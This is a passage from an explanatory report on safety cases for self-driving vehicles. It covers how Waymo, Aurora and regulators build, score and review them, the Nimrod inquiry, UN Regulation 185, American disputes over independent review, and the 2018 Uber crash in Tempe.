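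Waymo published these criteria three months before the release that caused the school-bus fault, so the release presumably passed them. Another criterion requires continuous monitoring, with the power to suspend the service. Monitoring or outside complaints led Waymo to the fault, but six to eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the repair of the cars. The criteria cover the right subject, but they evidently lacked a scenario in which a car has to stop for a bus and stay stopped, or else a target strict enough to fail the release.

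For each approval, the specialist responsible for each method reports the results, a steering committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. The company sets targets before each evaluation, but missing one does not automatically block a release. The groups consider all the criteria together, although a single event has stopped a deployment in the past. This flexibility is reasonable when a result rests on little data, but it also makes a bad result easier to explain away when the company is under commercial pressure. Setting the targets beforehand only partly prevents that.

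Other companies, like Waymo, rely on judgement here. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that developers combine requirements, performance measures, benchmarks and engineering judgement to decide whether they have tested enough. One participant stressed how hard it is to know how much road data is enough to show that a system is mature.

The Safety Board also decides how a release enters service. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, and limit the miles driven in each city. Suppose a release has an unknown fault that injures someone once every 5 million miles. If the whole fleet used it at once and drove 4 million miles a week, the expected number of injuries in the first week would be 0.8, compared with 0.04 if the board allowed only 200,000 miles. Gradual release gives the company time to notice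 the fault before many people have been exposed to it.

### Aurora and the Open Autonomy framework

A safety case framework is a general set of claims from which a company builds the case for a particular vehicle and use. Aurora has published the top four levels of its framework. The top claim is "Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five claims support it. Three are that the vehicle drives safely when everything works, stays safe when something fails, and copes with misuse and unavoidable events. The other two are that the company resolves the safety problems it finds and is trustworthy.

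Aurora selects the claims that apply to each use. In 2022, it counted about 200 claims for trucks with a person behind the wheel, nearly 500 for trucks without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and operate. Driverless trucks don't need the claims about training the person behind the wheel, but they need many others. A team gathers evidence for each claim, other staff assess it, and a board of senior managers can approve the case, reject it or restrict operations. When a test shows that a requirement isn't met, the board may also accept the remaining risk, so a completed case doesn't mean that the truck passed every test.

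Aurora completed its safety case before it began running trucks in Texas with no one in the cab in spring 2025, and shared the case with federal and state agencies, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US*. The public can see the framework Aurora used for the case but not the evidence in it.

Wagner and Carlan, of the safety company Edge Case Research, offer a framework that has nine levels of claims and that any developer can adapt. Its three main branches are "Live It Right" (the organisation is safe), "Engineer It Right" (the design is safe) and "Operate It Right" (the company deals with hazards that appear in service). Because deaths are too rare to measure before deployment, they want a company to justify its first release by combining tests, careful engineering, a good safety culture and close monitoring afterwards.

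The school-bus example shows how the three approaches divide the same work:

| Part of the school-bus case | Waymo | Aurora | Open Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the bus and staying stopped | Behavioural layer | Safe when everything works | Engineer It Right |
| Coping with a failed camera | Architectural layer | Safe when something fails | Engineer It Right |
| Advice from remote staff | In-service operational layer | Copes with misuse and unavoidable events | Operate It Right |
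| Whether managers act on warnings | No separate layer | Trustworthy company | Live It Right |

The difference in the last row matters most. Waymo supports its case with a safety management system, but Aurora and Open Autonomy make the organisation itself one of the main subjects of the argument. That is sensible, because outside readers depend on the company to report its failures as well as its successes. This branch of the argument is also the hardest to support, since most of the evidence that the company is trustworthy will come from the company itself.

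Open Autonomy also uses fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a hazard can arise, with an estimated rate for each cause. Suppose a car can illegally pass a school bus because it misses the stop arm (once in 10,000 encounters), because remote staff make a mistake (once in 20,000) or because another rule overrides the stop (once in 50,000). Since any of the three is enough, the rates add up to about 1 in 5,900. If remote staff turn out to make the mistake once in 5,000 encounters during the first months of service, the total rises to about 1 in 3,100. The company then knows that better training would help more than better cameras. But the total leaves out any cause that nobody has thought of.

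### Keeping a case valid after an update

A safety case describes a particular version of a car, and a robotaxi company may replace that version within weeks. Aurora's truck releases show how much an update can change. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the first validated driverless trips between Dallas and Houston, the second validated driving at night, and the third added El Paso. Daytime driving provides little evidence of whether a truck can detect a pedestrian on an unlit motorway, so each release needed new evidence.

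Wagner and Carlan propose a "live" safety case, in which software links every claim to the latest version of its evidence. When engineers change part of the car, the software identifies the claims that depend on that part, and someone rechecks them. This takes much less work than reviewing 500 claims by hand, but it relies on the links being complete. Someone drawing the links could easily have missed the one between Waymo's change to prediction in August 2025 and the claim that a car stays stopped for a school bus.

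Live cases therefore also use safety performance indicators. Unlike evidence, which the company collects to support a claim, these are measurements it monitors for signs that a claim may be false. For the school-bus case, an obvious indicator is the number of times a car moves past an extended stop arm. If the fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses a week and a new fault makes cars pass 1 in 200 of them, the indicator would show about five passings in the first week, even if nobody had linked the change that caused the fault to the claim.

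For hard braking, Aurora watches for a change in the usual rate, because a single instance may have prevented a crash.

Loba and colleagues set out a three-phase life cycle for the safety argument, based on requirements drawn from earlier research and their own experience. In baselining, engineers start from a general framework that fits many vehicles. In evolution, they adapt it to one vehicle by filling in details, removing claims that don't apply and adding missing ones. In continuous maintenance, they watch the indicators after deployment and update the argument.

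In one example, a driverless truck must pull over when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD), for instance because of heavy snow. The framework contains a claim that the truck classifies the weather correctly and another that it recognises when it has left the ODD. Neither claim shows that the truck then pulls over, so the engineers add that claim, with its own evidence. They also correct the framework, because otherwise every later safety case built from it would have the same gap.

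A warning from an indicator after deployment can lead to a small or a large change. If the truck fails to recognise snow more often than expected, the engineers may find that they set the limit too strictly and relax it. If the failures are dangerous, they have to improve the sensors or restrict the ODD, and rewrite that part of the argument. Relaxing the limit takes much less work, so a company should have to justify it as carefully as a change to the truck. Otherwise it could keep its safety case valid on paper by relaxing a limit each time the truck exceeds it.

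The life cycle is a clear plan, but Loba and colleagues illustrate it with one small example and have not tested it on a vehicle in service. Wagner and Carlan admit that live cases take a lot of time to build. Both approaches also assume that the company controls when its software changes. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products depend on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. A carmaker that buys its driving software would need a contract that prevents unannounced updates, or its safety case could describe software no longer in the car.

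Loba and colleagues insist that a company must never operate its vehicles without a valid argument, so when an indicator shows that a claim is false, the company has to act before it has finished the repair. Wagner and Carlan accept that this may mean grounding the fleet, though a narrower restriction is sometimes enough. Austin's school district requested a narrower restriction that would have kept Waymo's cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. This would have reduced the danger, but the claim would still have been false because school buses also stop on residential streets. To make the claim true without repairing the software, Waymo would have had to keep its cars off every street on a bus route while the buses were running.

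## How a safety case is judged, and by whom

A safety case with 500 claims is useful only if somebody can tell which claims have weak support. Within the company, staff who did not write the claims should check them. A regulator may also check them itself or rely on a hired assessor. No reviewer can repeat years of testing, so each has to decide how far to believe an argument written by someone who wants it accepted.

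### Scoring the support for each claim

Waymo calls its own method a case credibility assessment, and in 2025 it published guidance on the first part of it. In *Assessing a Safety Case*, Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues start at the bottom of the argument, with single claims and pieces of evidence. They score each claim for procedural support (whether the company has a defined process behind the claim) and for implementation support (whether people have followed that process). They score the status of each piece of evidence separately.

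Suppose an assessor is checking the claim that a robotaxi company finds every illegal school-bus passing within a day. With invented findings and an invented scale from 0 to 3, her scores might look like this:

| Score | What she finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural support | Written instructions require a search of all drives every night and a human check by noon | 3 |
| Implementation support | The search ran on only 51 of the last 60 nights | 1 |
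| Evidence status | The report comparing the search with cameras on the buses is a draft and covers older software | 1 |

Each low score needs a different fix. An engineer has to make the nightly search reliable, and somebody has to repeat the comparison with the current software.

Scores like these are better at detecting skipped work than gaps in what a company knows. A company could have a written procedure for listing rules that might conflict with stopping for a school bus, minutes of three meetings at which engineers followed it, and a signed report. The claim that nothing overrides the stop would earn full marks, even if the list left out the one conflict that mattered. Schnelle and colleagues accept that their method is not conclusive on its own. They also intend the results mainly for the company's internal decisions, so the public benefits only if managers act on them.

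Adding up the scores can also hide which claims lack support. If 490 of 500 claims have full support and ten have none, the case is 98% supported. That may be acceptable if the ten concern cleaning the seats, but not if one of them concerns the stop arm.

### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference that connects them. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University propose building confidence by listing such doubts and removing them one at a time. Suppose the claim is that a car that has stopped for a school bus stays stopped, and the evidence is 10,000 simulated stops.

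| Target of the doubt | Example | How engineers could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | The car may drive on when the bus driver waves to a parent | Stage the wave on a test track |
| The evidence | Some simulations may have ended before the bus left | Check the length of every run |
| The inference | The simulator may omit the feature that clears a path for buses, so a simulated car could stay put where a real one would move | Run the complete driving software in the simulator |

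Engineers write down each doubt, look for evidence that settles it, and record any doubt that remains. That evidence can raise new doubts. If the track tests show that the car ignores the wave, a reviewer might point out that every tester wore a bright jacket, and that the car might respond differently to someone in ordinary clothes.

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of doubts removed out of the number found, such as four out of six. This score is not a probability. If a reviewer finds three more doubts, it falls to four out of nine, although the car is as safe as before. A company could also raise its score by listing forty trivial doubts and removing them all. A reader therefore learns more from the list of doubts than from the score.

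Nobody can list every doubt about a safety case, but two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many they have missed. Suppose the first finds 12 and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's doubts, so her 10 are probably about half of all the doubts, which makes the total about 20. Together they have found 16, which leaves about four. The method comes from counting wild animals, and software inspectors have used it too. It assumes that every doubt is equally easy to find. In practice both reviewers will notice the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones, so four is probably too low.

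Some of the best doubts about a safety case come from outside the company. Waymo's recall reports are public, so any developer can check whether its own software has a rule that might override a stop for a school bus. Bus drivers in Austin could probably raise several more doubts.

### Confidence as a number

A board that has to approve or reject a release may want one figure for its confidence in the top claim. The obvious method is to give each supporting claim a probability and combine the probabilities. Suppose an argument needs five claims to be true, and an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, she can be 77% sure of all five (0.95 to the power of 5). If she doesn't know how they are related, her five doubts of 5% add up to at most 25%, so she can be at least 75% sure.

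Combining the confidence in each claim into one figure doesn't give useful results for a large safety case. With 500 claims and 1% doubt about each, multiplying the confidences as if the claims were independent gives an overall confidence below 1%. Adding the doubts gives 500%, which is not a usable figure. The result also depends on how finely engineers divide the argument. If they replace one claim at 95% with ten smaller ones at 95% each, multiplying gives a confidence of only 60%, even though the car hasn't changed.

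Weighted averages have the opposite fault, because they can hide a hazard for which the case has no support. Suppose a case covers ten equally weighted hazards, with 95% confidence that the car handles each of the first nine and no support for the tenth, a child running into the road. The average is 85.5%, which seems respectable even though the car may not brake for children.

NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve proposed methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). The inventors had seldom tested their methods by experiment or against past cases, and usually offered a worked example with a plausible answer instead. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and found that every method could give an implausible answer.

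Several of the twelve used Dempster–Shafer theory or something close to it. This theory lets an assessor divide her belief among the possible answers and leave part of it uncommitted. Its rule for combining two people's beliefs can go badly wrong when they disagree, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh had pointed out long before. Suppose two investigators want to know why a car passed a school bus:

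| Cause | First investigator | Second investigator | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car missed the stop arm | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Remote staff made a mistake | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| The map was wrong | 1% | 1% | 100% |

The rule multiplies the two beliefs in each cause and then scales the results to add up to 100%. Only the map error has a product above zero, so the rule makes it certain, even though both investigators consider it very unlikely. Defenders of the theory reply that nobody should assign zero to a possible cause. If each investigator gives 98% to the favoured cause and 1% to each of the others, the combined belief in the map error is only 0.5%, which is sensible. But an assessor can hardly rely on a method whose answer moves from 0.5% to 100% when each investigator gives the other's favoured cause 0% instead of 1%.

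Graydon and Holloway concluded that methods for quantifying confidence in a safety case need much more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. Their criticism applies less to numbers for narrow, measurable claims, such as how often a car misses a school bus's stop arm. For the case as a whole, a board would learn more from a list of the remaining doubts than from a number.

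### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe will fall into confirmation bias, noticing evidence for what they already believe and explaining away the rest. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. An engineer with that task who sees a record of 3,000 encounters without a missed stop arm will look for untested conditions, such as a bus with a broken light.

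The search for defeaters partly answers this objection, because engineers have to write down why they may be wrong. But the same engineers usually want the case approved, and they decide when to stop searching. A company could give the search to a separate team and reward that team for raising doubts that lead to changes in the car. Leveson's alternative needs the same arrangement, since engineers can also overlook an inconvenient hazard in an analysis meant to find hazards.

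The best-known failure of a safety case concerned the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful case would have been the best opportunity to catch the design flaws behind the fire. But the people who wrote the actual case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified" without making this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence.

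The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had not done that job properly. So an outside reviewer is not enough if the reviewer wants to please the client or shares the client's assumptions. If a robotaxi company has a good record over hundreds of millions of miles, both the company and its assessor could easily come to assume that its cars are safe anyway.

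Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", so that their writers would think about danger. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the equipment. A case with 500 claims does not follow this advice well, but a company could partly follow it by giving reviewers a summary of the weakest claims, supported by the full case.

The evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is weak. Industries have usually adopted them after a disaster, along with other reforms. After the Piper Alpha explosion, for example, Britain moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator at about the same time as it introduced safety cases. If accidents then fell, nobody could easily separate the effect of safety cases from that of a stricter regulator, better equipment or managers' fear of another disaster. This doesn't show that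 safety cases fail, and the alternatives have not been tested much better.

We could learn more from robotaxis, because their faults come to light quickly and regulators publish recalls. For each recall, a regulator could check whether the company's safety case had contained a relevant claim, whether reviewers had doubted it, and how any doubts were handled. Safety cases would deserve more trust if they had identified most of the faults in advance, while Leveson's criticism would look much stronger if they had missed nearly all of them.

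### What the UN rules require

Regulators have not waited for that evidence. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26), which share most of their technical content. Japan's representative, who helped to lead the drafting, explained that they depend more on a company's processes, its safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Manufacturers have four main duties:

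- They must run a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, from development to use on the road. Sidley notes that the draft included periodic audits by people inside and outside the company.
- They must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that each kind of test is credible. A late amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) would make them state the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools.
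- They must write a safety case that describes the system and supports the claim that it is free from unreasonable risk, while driving at least as safely as a competent and careful human.
- They must monitor the cars in service, report serious events to the authorities, and install a recorder that keeps data about the automated driving.

The duty to report requires a definition of "serious". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the draft's threshold of "medical attention" might include somebody who goes to a pharmacy for a plaster. It also objected to counting every car that needs towing, because minor sensor damage can immobilise an otherwise sound robotaxi. These are fair points about crashes, but very high thresholds would leave regulators with too few reports to notice a pattern. Consumer Reports wants companies to report how many miles the ADS drove, whether it had left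 its ODD and whether remote staff were involved. With that information, a regulator can give minor incidents less weight while still receiving reports of them.

Monitoring can also use near misses. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of possible indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832 at telling crashes from normal driving. A score of 0.883 means that, given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the indicator ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. That is a good result, but it comes from human drivers. The gap also shrinks before almost any rear-end crash, so recognising a crash is much easier than predicting next month's crash rate.

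Even basic definitions are still under discussion. In May, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed that "other road users" should include animals. Some other experts wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviours a car may meet, in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. The experts agreed to discuss the definition further.

### How an authority reviews the case

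Under Regulation 185, a national approval authority reviews the manufacturer's work before the vehicle goes on sale. It may give much of the work to a technical service, an organisation that tests and inspects vehicles on its behalf. The review has several stages:

1. The authority audits the safety management system. It checks, for example, that the safety policy sets out who is responsible for safety and how the company involves its staff, as GlobalAutoRegs records.
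2. It assesses the test environments, including whether the simulator predicts what the real car does.
3. It examines the safety case and looks for claims without enough support.
4. It runs confirmatory tests of its own.
5. After approval, it receives the manufacturer's reports from the road.

In the fourth stage, the authority can test the claims in the manufacturer's safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) describes how an assessor may draw on those claims, the description of the system and the ODD when choosing scenarios. If a manufacturer claims that its car recognises a stopped school bus from 78 metres away, an assessor could park a muddy bus at that distance with a low sun behind it. A few tests like this can disprove a claim if the car fails one, but they can't prove it.

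The quality of the review depends on the authority that conducts it. In January, Switzerland asked whether authorities that accept another country's approval also need the expertise the regulation demands. Britain's representative answered that only the authority granting the approval does, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). This saves dozens of countries from repeating the same review, but approval from the least demanding authority can then give a vehicle access to every participating market. Europe has had this problem before, because carmakers there can choose which national authority to apply to and often pay the technical service themselves. The European Union tightened its supervision of these authorities and technical services after Volkswagen's diesel scandal.

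Britain pointed out in September that some of Regulation 185's requirements have no instructions for assessing them, and that some of its instructions don't correspond to any requirement. An assessor could therefore approve a car without checking every requirement. Britain asked whether to align the instructions with the requirements, simplify the instructions or remove them.

Some proposals would change who answers for the case. Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency have considered letting a supplier get approval for an ADS as a separate unit, which several carmakers could then install. This would avoid repeated reviews of the same software, but the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and the law might not make clear which of them is responsible after a crash. The Netherlands has proposed a management system for AI that would cover training data, changes to models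 and monitoring, so that authorities need not approve each model update. That would suit companies that release software every few weeks. But it would rely heavily on the company to judge which updates are harmless, and a company can misjudge one, as Waymo probably did when it changed its prediction software in August 2025.

### When the UN rules take effect

The six-month period for objections to Regulation 185 was still running in early December. Unless enough countries object to block it, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. Under the United Nations notice, a country may also accept the regulation but declare that it won't apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had predicted that the regulation would enter into force in about a month, which does not match the treaty procedure.

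GTR 26 has no such date, because it binds manufacturers only where a country brings it into national law. NHTSA explains that a country that cannot do so is expected to give written notice. Who assesses the safety case under the GTR also depends on the country, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Officials plan at least two rounds of amendments to both texts, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A first workshop on applying the rules took place in October 2026. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, said in the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the rules should not be taken as "the definitive validation of this technology". He is right, because an approval under Regulation 185 records one authority's opinion of one manufacturer's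 argument.

### The American dispute over independent review

Under American self-certification, a manufacturer could write a safety case that no official reads until something goes wrong. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA in February that safety cases might become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants either NHTSA or independent experts to check them, and it opposes letting a safety case exempt a vehicle from the ordinary federal standards. In its December 2024 national survey, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for self-driving vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted less strict standards.

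AAMVA (2026), the association of the officials who run motor vehicle departments, asked NHTSA to require advance approval, review by an independent third party, regular updates and a public summary of every safety case, with trade secrets removed. The Center for Auto Safety and OOIDA, which represents independent truck drivers, have long argued that voluntary disclosure by developers is not enough.

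The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports safety cases and supported the adoption of GTR 26, but it opposes review before deployment. Its main arguments are:

- NHTSA has no legal power to approve a vehicle in advance, and no organisation set up to do it.
- No country yet has the expertise to assess a safety case as deeply as the UN text expects.
- The text sets no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal, so a review could delay cars that would save lives.
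- It doesn't settle what qualifications an independent reviewer needs, whether the reviewer may work for the manufacturer, or who is liable if an approved car proves dangerous.

The first argument describes present law, which Congress can change. The second is stronger. If an expert needs two hours for each of 500 claims, one review takes 1,000 hours, about half a working year, and the company may have replaced the software several times by then. But a regulator could review the whole case once and then check only the claims that an update affects. It could also start with the claims that matter most, such as those about children, emergency crews and roadworks.

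The Alliance proposes that NHTSA examine documents and audit companies after deployment instead. This would take less work and could still catch a careless company, but the public would carry the risk until an audit took place. By then the company would have cars on the road, customers and a strong reason to defend its earlier decision. The Alliance also wants to let a manufacturer's own staff do the reviewing if they are separate enough from the engineers. These staff understand the product better than any outsider, but their employer still decides their promotion. As the Nimrod case showed, hiring an outside firm does not remove the problem, since the firm may want the next contract. A reviewer chosen by the regulator and paid by the manufacturer through a fee would have less reason to be lenient towards the manufacturer or its engineers.

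The Alliance's most interesting objection is that a list of defeaters may end up in front of a jury as proof that the company knew of a danger, since American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise engineers not to write down their doubts, which would ruin the most useful part of the review. To prevent this, the Alliance wants to keep internal safety analyses from counting as admissions in court. Full protection would go too far, because it would help a company that knew its cars were passing stopped school buses and did nothing about it. A narrower rule could protect only companies that recorded a doubt and acted on it within a reasonable time.

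### A safety-case duty in American law

Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390) in February. According to Sidley, the bill would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over vehicles with an ADS and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. As introduced, it also required manufacturers to have a safety case.

The effect of such a duty depends on what happens to the safety case once it is written. A manufacturer might only have to keep the case on file, or it might have to send it to NHTSA, which could then have the power to stop the cars. Supporters of independent review want the second kind of law, while the industry wants something closer to the first, with audits. The choice matters more if federal law replaces state rules. If Congress took away California's power to restrict a fleet without giving NHTSA a similar power, manufacturers would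 have a new duty to write safety cases, but fewer officials could act on a bad one. Consumer Reports therefore wants states and cities to keep their authority, also because local officials deal with school zones and emergency crews every day.

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, which would have included independent assessments of participating companies' safety cases. On 31 July 2026 it opened a public docket for comments on the update to its voluntary guidance. Possible chapter topics include roadworks, emergency crews, the safety case, the safety management system, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment. NHTSA intends to publish draft chapters one by one and then combine them.

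In October, NHTSA still described the safety case as a possible topic for this guidance, which suggests that companies had no federal duty to write one. Guidance can give companies a common structure and make their cases easier to compare, but companies can ignore it, and those with the weakest cases have the most reason to do so.

### Who can refuse a case

Elsewhere, and in some American states, officials can refuse permission before a car carries passengers.

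| Place | Who sees the case | When | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A national approval authority and its technical service | Before type approval | The approval authority |
| United Kingdom | The transport secretary's officials, including the Vehicle Certification Agency | Before authorisation | The transport secretary |
| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles, under rules it proposed in 2025 | Before it grants a driverless permit | The department, which can also suspend or restrict a permit later |
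| China | National regulators, under a rule that builds on the UN draft | Before a model may go on sale | National regulators for the model, and city authorities for its use on their roads |

The European Union had its own regulation on fully automated vehicles before the UN acted. According to EUR-Lex, the systems are so complex that, in addition to tests, manufacturers must demonstrate in writing that the car poses no unreasonable risk over its lifetime. This written demonstration is close to a safety case, even where the law doesn't use that term.

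The British government plans to start its full system in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can apply for permits to run pilot passenger services. The local licensing authority must also consent to any service that resembles a taxi, so a city can refuse a car that the national government is willing to accept. British guidance on road trials has called for companies to publish a shortened version of their safety case, which shows that AAMVA's idea of a public summary is feasible.

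China's representative told the UN group in January that the country's national rule would add more detailed provisions to the draft GTR. More detail gives manufacturers a clearer target and assessors less room for discretion. It may also make it easier to train a car just to pass.

California has the most experience of withdrawing permission. It imposed its freeway ban in November 2026 because of how Waymo's cars behaved on the road, and did not need to find a flaw in the company's written argument. When Waymo submits evidence to get the ban lifted, officials can compare it with what the company said after its May recall, when it also believed it had fixed the problem.

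## When trust in a self-driving vehicle is justified

Californian officials can study Waymo's evidence before they decide whether to let its cars back onto freeways. People who order a ride or cross the road in front of one of the cars also have to decide how far to trust it, but they can't study that evidence first.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as getting into the car. A person may trust robotaxis but walk because the fare is too high, or distrust them but take one because the last bus has gone.

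A car's trustworthiness is how capable it really is, and a person's trust is calibrated when it matches that capability. Lee and See call it overtrust when people trust a system more than its capability warrants, and distrust when they trust it less. An overtrusting driver may look away from the road in a car that only assists with driving, while a distrustful one may drive home exhausted instead of taking a safer ride in a self-driving car. Calibrated trust also varies with the situation, so a Waymo passenger might reasonably trust the car more at an ordinary junction than at a row of cones.

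People can have calibrated trust by luck. Suppose a man trusts any car with a spinning sensor on its roof. If he gets into a safe one, his trust matches its capability, but he would have trusted a dangerous car with the same sensor just as much. Trust is justified only if it rests on reasons that would be absent, or at least much less likely, if the car were unsafe.

### Ten smooth rides and a pedestrian

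Suppose a passenger trusts a robotaxi service after ten smooth rides. A dangerous service that seriously injures someone once in 10,000 rides would still give her ten rides without an injury 99.9% of the time, and a service a hundred times safer would do so 99.999% of the time. Her rides therefore give her hardly any reason to think the car is safe. They are better evidence about common faults. If the car braked jerkily on one ride in five, she would have had ten smooth rides only about 11% of the time.

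A pedestrian on the same street never agreed to rely on the car, but her safety depends on its braking whether or not she trusts it. Some of the definitions that Lee and See review treat trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, but nobody asked her whether she was willing. She can still overtrust the car, for instance by stepping out in the belief that robotaxis always stop. But her own trust matters less than that of the officials who let the car onto her street. They accepted a risk on her behalf, so they owe her good reasons. A pleasant demonstration ride is not enough, because an official learns no more from it than a passenger does.

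### Why somebody else has to check

The case for outside checking has four steps:

1. Most people cannot inspect the evidence that a car is safe.
2. Their trust must therefore rest on somebody's word or on a public record.
3. A developer's word is weak evidence, because the developer would probably say the same of an unsafe car.
4. Justified trust therefore needs independent checking, open data, or commitments that would cost the developer dearly if the car were unsafe.

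Most people could not check the evidence even if all of it were published, because few passengers have the training or the weeks needed to work through 500 claims. They cannot check the evidence for lifts or medicines either. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession, not because they know the particular engineer. Such trust is reasonable as long as the regulation would stop a bad engineer.

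A developer's word that its car is safe adds little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 98 of every 100 developers with safe cars would call them safe, and so would 90 of every 100 with unsafe cars. Someone who was 50% confident that a car was safe would be only 52% confident after hearing its developer call it safe. If an independent assessor approves 90 of every 100 safe cars and 10 of every 100 unsafe ones, her approval alone would raise confidence from 50% to 90%. The developers of the unsafe cars don't have to be lying, since many could sincerely believe in a car whose worst fault they have not found.

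A developer's claims are more credible when they are specific. "Our cars are safe" is hard to disprove, but a regulator can check a statement about how many miles the cars drove last month and how many people they hit, and can punish the company if it is false. Admissions of fault are even more credible. When Waymo files a recall report about school buses, readers have good reason to believe it, because a company is unlikely to invent a fault in its own cars.

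A company can also back its safety claims with money. Suppose Waymo had promised to pay $1 million for every crash with a serious injury. Over its published record to June 2026, that would have cost $3 million, compared with $58 million if its cars had been in such crashes as often as human drivers. A company that privately expected the larger bill would be less willing to make the promise.

The law can impose a similar cost. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) reports that Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate people injured by a car that was driving itself. This gives the insurer a reason to examine the car and charge more to insure a dangerous one. Liability is a weaker sign of safety if the company could go bankrupt before it pays, or if it is taking large risks with investors' money.

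### Whether a long record is enough

Airline passengers seldom know who inspects the aircraft. They trust it mostly because airliners rarely crash. One could argue that a robotaxi fleet that has driven hundreds of millions of miles safely needs no inspector either.

This is partly right, but Waymo's record is convincing because the company publishes its mileage, the law requires it to report crashes, and outsiders have made their own comparisons with human drivers. Without such checks, people would have to trust the developer's own figures.

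A good record can also be weak evidence about rare events. Cruise said its cars had driven more than five million miles before one first injured a pedestrian, in October 2023. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would average about 1.7 injury crashes with pedestrians over that distance, and would have none about 18% of the time. Cruise's clean record was therefore compatible with its cars being no better than human drivers. Before Uber's fatal crash in 2018, its test cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. That is roughly 560,000 miles, less than 1% of the average distance human drivers travel for each person they kill.

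Frequent software updates weaken the argument further. Aircraft change slowly, and regulators review the changes, but robotaxi passengers can't tell from a fleet's total mileage whether the latest update has broken something that used to work.

### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a main road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes independently of the regulator, reconstructed what the software did. These are the main steps in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

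| Seconds before impact | How the software interpreted the woman |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | A bicycle travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane |
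| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing. It could have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

When the software finally recognised the emergency, it waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms, and the software did not warn the operator during it. After the delay, the car was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alarm, began to slow gently and hit her at 39 mph. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the emergency, and the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to act, it would have hit her at about 24 mph.

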